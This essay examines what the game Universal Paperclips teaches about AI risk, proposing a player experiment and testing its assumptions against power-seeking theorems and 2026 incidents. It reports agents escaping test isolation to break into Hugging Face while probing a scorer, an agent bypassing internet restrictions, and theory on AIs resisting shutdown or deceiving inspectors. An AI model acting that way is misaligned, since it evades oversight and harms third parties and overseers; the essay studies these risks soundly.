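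People in these experiments played *Spent* for about 11 minutes and *Bad News* for about 15, whereas *Universal Paperclips* takes hours. The extra time could help players notice how every upgrade serves the goal, but it could also lead them to stop thinking about what the numbers represent, much as guilt faded with repeated play in the experiments on villainous roles.

Most people already have opinions about poverty and fake news, but many players of Lantz's game have never thought about a superintelligent machine. They might be easier to influence, but a new opinion that nothing else in their lives supports might also disappear sooner. Researchers can also check whether a headline is true, but nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. They can therefore grade a player's understanding of Bostrom's argument, but not the player's estimate of the danger.

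The people who took part also differ from ordinary players. Those in the 2019 survey had chosen to play a game about misinformation and then to answer questions about it, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most people. Paying people to play avoids this bias, but paid players may want only to finish. Lantz's claim depends on players becoming so absorbed that they want paperclips for a while, so an experiment with paid players could miss the effect.

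### A test that could decide between the views

A better experiment would randomly assign people to one of four groups:

1. The first group plays a shortened *Universal Paperclips* that reaches the end of the Earth in about an hour.
2. The second group watches recordings of those games, one for each player, so that players and watchers see the same events.
3. The third group reads Bostrom's argument in plain language.
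4. The fourth group plays an unrelated game for the same length of time.

Peng, Lee and Heeter made a similar comparison between playing, watching and reading in 2010, using *Darfur is Dying*, a game about refugees in Sudan. The unrelated game has to be chosen carefully. Seabrooke and colleagues point out that *Tetris* differs from *Bad News* in too many ways to be an ideal control. Here the best choice would be another incremental game, perhaps about a bakery, with the same equations and no AI. If players of the bakery game could explain which goals a sand-counting machine would pursue as well as players of the paperclip game could, they would be learning this from the genre rather than from the story about AI.

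Researchers could ask about people's existing views at least a week before the session, hiding these questions among others, as Roussos and Dovidio did with meritocracy. They could then compare the game's effect on newcomers with its effect on people who already know the paperclip argument, without alerting anyone to the subject just before they play. After the session, everyone who had played or watched would first say what the game was about. All four groups would then answer questions on four outcomes.

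To test transfer, researchers would ask participants what else an AI would try to get, do or prevent if its only goal were to count the grains of sand on a beach. Graders who didn't know which group a participant was in would count how many of Bostrom's subgoals the answer included and note whether it explained them. Participants would also rate how much reason each of 20 other machines had to gain more resources. Half the machines would have a strong reason and half would have none, so researchers could measure how well participants told the two kinds apart separately from how suspicious they were of machines in general.

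To measure sympathy, a study would have people read about a new AI system that had harmed someone while pursuing its goal, then ask how much they blamed it and whether they would shut it down. Asking only about the paperclip machine might measure only fondness for that character.

**Inevitability.** People would estimate the chance that somebody builds a dangerous superintelligence and, separately, the chance of disaster if somebody does. They would also say how much laws or treaties could reduce the danger.

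To show how seriously they take the danger, people would say how much attention governments should pay to it compared with pandemics and nuclear war, and whether the idea struck them as silly.

Everyone would answer again a month later. The views make different predictions:

| View | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Playing teaches instrumental convergence | Players explain more subgoals than the bakery group and can tell which machines have no reason to expand | Players expect every machine to expand, or do no better than the bakery group |
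| It creates sympathy for the machine | Players excuse the new AI more than watchers and readers do | Players understand the machine's reasons and still shut it down as readily |
| It makes disaster feel inevitable | Players think a dangerous AI is more likely to be built and that laws would do less | Players raise only their estimate of what happens if somebody builds one |
| It makes the danger a joke | Players take the danger less seriously than the bakery group | Players take it as seriously as readers do |
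| Players make the meaning | What people thought the game was about predicts their answers better than which group they were in | Players give similar answers whatever they thought the game was about |

More than one view could be right, since players might understand the argument better than the bakery group and also find the danger sillier. The reading group also has a practical purpose. If people learn as much from ten minutes of reading as from an hour of play, the game's advantage would have to be that more people choose to play than to read.

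The experiment would need far more people than most of those described above. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people. For a difference of 0.2, slightly below the average effect on explicit attitudes in Kolek and colleagues' meta-analysis, this comes to about 393 in each group, or 1,572 in all. If a quarter of them failed to return after a month, the researchers would have to start with 524 in each group, or 2,096. Even this might not be enough to compare playing with watching, because both groups see the same story and may differ by less than either differs from the bakery group. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 1,570 people in each group, before allowing for anyone who dropped out.

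## How well the game's AI matches real AI systems

An experiment could show what players learn from *Universal Paperclips*, but not whether the game's model of AI is accurate. When Lantz released the game in 2017, there was little real AI to compare it with. Companies now sell AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, so we can check some of the game's assumptions against how real systems behave. For the other assumptions, the best evidence is still mathematical and philosophical.

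### Where the goal comes from

The game's AI makes paperclips because somebody told it to, so players may think that a better-worded request would have avoided the disaster. LessWrong's new name for the paperclip maximizer, "squiggle maximizer", was meant to prevent this misreading. Yudkowsky gave Wired a different account, in which, as the AI improves, its developers "lose control of what goal it is carrying out".

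When engineers train an AI by reward, its goal can be badly specified or badly learned. The engineers choose a measure of success, and training adjusts the system's internal numbers, called parameters, until it scores well. The goal is badly specified if the measure leaves out something the engineers care about. It is badly learned if the measure is fine but the system comes to pursue something else that coincided with high scores during training.

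Suppose a company trains an AI to run a paperclip factory and rewards it for every clip. The AI pours waste acid into a river because doing so doesn't reduce its reward. The company specified the goal badly and can improve it by adding a penalty for pollution.

A second company rewards exactly what it wants, which is clean, safe production. But whenever its AI did well in training, a green light on the control panel was also on. The AI may have learned to pursue clean, safe production, or it may have learned to keep the light on. Either goal would earn the same score as long as the light was accurate. The company might discover the difference only when the AI found another way to switch the light on. The company would need training cases in which the light was wrong, or some way to inspect what the AI had learned. Rewording the instruction wouldn't help, because it already described what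 the company wanted.

Bad learning is a particular concern with today's agents, because nobody writes their goals into their code. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk* (existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival) *are wrong*, Turner (2024) argues that rewards are tools for adjusting a system's parameters, and that using them doesn't create a system that seeks reward. He thinks older warnings about AI, including those in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, rest on a misunderstanding of this kind of training. If he is right, we can't assume that an AI rewarded for paperclips will want paperclips, but we still can't assume that it will want what its makers intended.

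A real AI system might not have goals in a strong sense. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) gives the usual reasons for expecting goals before challenging the argument. Systems that pursue goals are likely to be valuable, so companies have a reason to build them, and training may produce them even when nobody intends it. It is therefore reasonable for the game to start with a machine that has a goal, but its account of how the machine got that goal is more misleading.

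Value drift is the part of the game closest to Yudkowsky's account. It puts the player in the developers' position, with a problem that a clearer instruction can't fix. But the game has no explanation of what the probes learned or why, so players may blame drift on bad luck.

### One goal that never changes

The AI in Lantz's game has a single goal that it can never fully satisfy. Today's AI agents get many different tasks, most of which have an end point, such as fixing a bug or booking a flight. Their developers also train them to balance several goals, such as being helpful and refusing dangerous requests.

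The philosophical paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that Bostrom's thesis moves from the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals to the claim that the agent will pursue power. The second claim is much harder to establish, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one. To predict a catastrophe, we would have to show that an AI cared so little about the consequences that it would accept disempowering all of humanity to get what it wanted. The game skips this step by giving the player no other goal that could be a reason to hold back.

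Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with countries, and have some sympathy with the objection that a state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, since it may also care a little about the people who live in them. But the comparison is less reassuring for an AI as powerful as the one in Lantz's game, because the danger of war also restrains states. A country that could defeat every rival at no risk would have only its concern for foreigners to hold it back.

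The machine's goal also never changes, as Bostrom's argument would lead us to expect. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that wants paperclips is irrational if it neglects the means of getting them. But once it stops wanting paperclips, it no longer has that goal to neglect, so the change isn't a failure.

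A LessWrong reply to *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* accepts that an AI needn't be built to protect its goals but argues that the ones we build plausibly will be. Humans care now about what happens later, and would resist a pill that made them indifferent to their children. The reply adds that current AI systems seem a bit like this too, and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful ones that aren't. If that's right, the fixed goal Lantz gives the game's AI is a reasonable guess about future machines, even if rationality doesn't require an AI to keep its goal.

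### Perfect patience

Players get bored, but the AI they play values a paperclip made in a million years as highly as one made today. Researchers represent impatience with a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives after $t$ steps is worth $\gamma^t$ times as much as the same reward now.

Suppose a machine can either make one clip a day forever, or spend 100 days building a factory and then make ten a day forever. Building the factory is better if

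$$\frac{10\,\gamma^{100}}{1-\gamma} > \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

which holds when $\gamma$ is greater than about 0.977. A machine that values tomorrow's clip at 99 per cent of today's will build the factory. One that values it at 95 per cent won't, even though both want as many clips as they can get.

Patience also matters in the best-known mathematical result on instrumental convergence, from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible. Turner and colleagues asked which action is best for most sets of rewards, rather than for one particular set.

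Suppose an agent can either allow someone to shut it down, which leaves it in one state permanently, or stay on and settle in any of three rooms. Each of these four final states has a different reward, and a perfectly patient agent always heads for the highest one. The rewards can be arranged in 24 ways. The highest reward is on shutdown in 6 of them and in one of the rooms in the other 18, so staying on is best in three-quarters of the arrangements, even though nobody gave the agent a goal of surviving.

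If an arrangement of rewards makes shutdown best, swapping the rewards of shutdown and the first room makes staying on best. Shutdown therefore can't be best in more than half of the arrangements. The same proof works in any environment where one choice offers a copy of everything the other does, plus something more.

Turner and colleagues define power as the agent's average ability to achieve a wide range of goals. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a patient agent with $n$ final states to choose from can expect

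$$\mathbb{E}[\max(r_1,\dots,r_n)] = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

An agent stuck in one state can expect a reward of 1/2, an agent with two options 2/3, and the agent with three rooms 3/4. The same idea applies to *Pac-Man*, where the player can do more by staying alive. Avoiding the ghosts is best under most ways of assigning rewards, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

An agent that optimized only for its next step would have no such reason to keep its options open. Some of the theorem's results also cover impatient agents, but those results require symmetries that few environments have.

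Even a patient agent can choose shutdown when that brings the highest reward, as it does when Lantz's machine takes itself apart to make its last few clips.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, while real tasks involve hidden information and trained systems are rarely optimal. They also note that it counts every arrangement of rewards equally, whereas developers try to choose good ones. The researchers still expect the main conclusions to carry over. They conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they make no claim about when AI might seek power on a large scale. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how much such theorems reveal about the danger from AI and raises five challenges to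 them.

### More choices or more power

The theorem's agent keeps its options open, but a player of Lantz's game is more likely to remember the AI's hoarding. The philosopher Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that an agent can do one without the other. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires, and asks what she would probably choose.

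If Sia has to choose once between two acts, her desires are equally likely to favour either. Gallow does find that she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or give her more choices later. But he finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence, and he concludes that the convergence thesis is "mostly false".

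He illustrates the difference between choices and survival with a version of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option that keeps her alive and ends the game. Or she can play, with a one-in-six chance of dying, and face the same decision again if she survives. Most of the plans open to her begin with playing, because playing leads to further decisions. An agent with random desires would therefore probably play, even though it might die.

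Gallow also complains that people overlook what it takes to get useful things. Being a billionaire would help him, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, improving her mind or hoarding resources would only make them wait longer.

Much depends on Gallow's assumption that Sia's desires are random, so that how much she would like one possible world can't be inferred from how much she likes another. By contrast, someone who wants paperclips and prefers a thousand to ten will almost certainly prefer a million to a thousand, so each further increase in resources helps them. Arbital's version of the thesis counts goals simple enough for a short program to express, and many of these may have a similar pattern. The two sides therefore disagree partly about which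 goals to count. Neither way of counting identifies the goals that training produces, and Gallow himself calls for more careful empirical work on what future AI systems are likely to desire.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between them. He finds at least "an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much, because we often can't say which of an agent's options would give it more power until we know its goals. The claim becomes more useful for an agent with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. An AI with a fleet of HypnoDrones is in that position, so the game shows convergence in the case where the argument is strongest. The lesson is much less certain for a weaker AI that could easily lose by grabbing too much power.

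### The lone machine

*Universal Paperclips* has only one AI until its own probes rebel. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that they mostly make a similar assumption, treating AI as a stand-alone agent whose abilities keep growing. Almost none discuss the chips, money, infrastructure and institutions that this growth would depend on.

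Lantz does better than these papers in one respect, because his machine keeps running into material shortages. But his world has no regulators, no owners who want a profit, and no other company with an equally capable AI. He also lets creativity grow faster than the number of processors. By contrast, Thorstad, one of the few exceptions Bareis and colleagues found, argues that progress in AI will run into physical limits on chips and falling returns to research.

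Bareis and colleagues conclude that the disasters in these papers are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritize. Their evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. A paper that omits chips may have a weak argument, but the omission doesn't show that a chip shortage would prevent a disaster. They also searched only two databases of indexed journals, although much of the debate takes place in books and on blogs. They ran the search in September 2024, so it doesn't cover what AI agents have done since.

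### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when the agents broke into Hugging Face, the site that also hosts the altered copy of Lantz's game. METR, which tests advanced AI, investigated the attack and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. About 1,200 agents that the test was supposed to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

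This is some evidence for instrumental reasoning. The agents sought access and information that nobody had offered them, apparently because it would help with something else. They didn't need to hate Hugging Face or want to rule anything to do this. In 2016, by contrast, Arbital described AI programs as well short of the abilities that instrumental reasoning would require. For example, a program has no reason to seek computing power unless it understands that it is a program and that it achieves more with more computing power.

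But the agents were taking a hacking test, so attacking computers was part of the task. An agent that broke into a website while doing bookkeeping would be stronger evidence that very different goals lead to the same behaviour. The agents also seemed to have a limited aim, understanding a scorer, and could stop once they had achieved it, whereas a paperclip maximizer would have reason to keep the computers it had captured.

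It is also unclear whether the goal was badly specified or badly learned. The agents may have followed an instruction to do well on the test too literally, or earlier training may have rewarded high scores so often that they learned to pursue them in ways nobody had asked for. They also may not have planned very far ahead. Arbital points out that if a system does better whenever it gets more computing power, training could reinforce whatever it did beforehand. The system could then acquire resources out of habit, like a player who buys a processor because the button has lit up.

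The game's single machine is a poor model of the incident. Hundreds of agents shared what they found, and hundreds of others didn't join the attack, though not necessarily because they refused. A player who has managed a swarm of drones may understand this kind of group better than someone who imagines one giant computer. But Lantz's drones only follow a slider, so the player never has to consider what drones might tell each other.

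### Overseers who take trust back

Human overseers in the game can only give the machine more Trust. In a real incident, OpenAI's overseers intervened, but not quickly. The company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, and then moved to contain them.

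In August, OpenAI paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the pause lasted two weeks, and the company delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August.

Another pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that on 20 September an agent in training had got round restrictions on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer and reported that OpenAI would resume training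 only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

Humans remain passive throughout *Universal Paperclips*. Players who conclude from this that humans will always be passive have learned something false about the companies building AI in 2026.

These pauses don't show what would happen with a more capable AI. OpenAI could stop the training because it controlled the computers, and it did so after somebody noticed a problem. Turner and colleagues warn that agents maximizing their long-run average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible". An AI that couldn't prevent a pause might still have reason to hide whatever would cause one, just as a maximizer would have reason to deceive inspectors who limited its machines.
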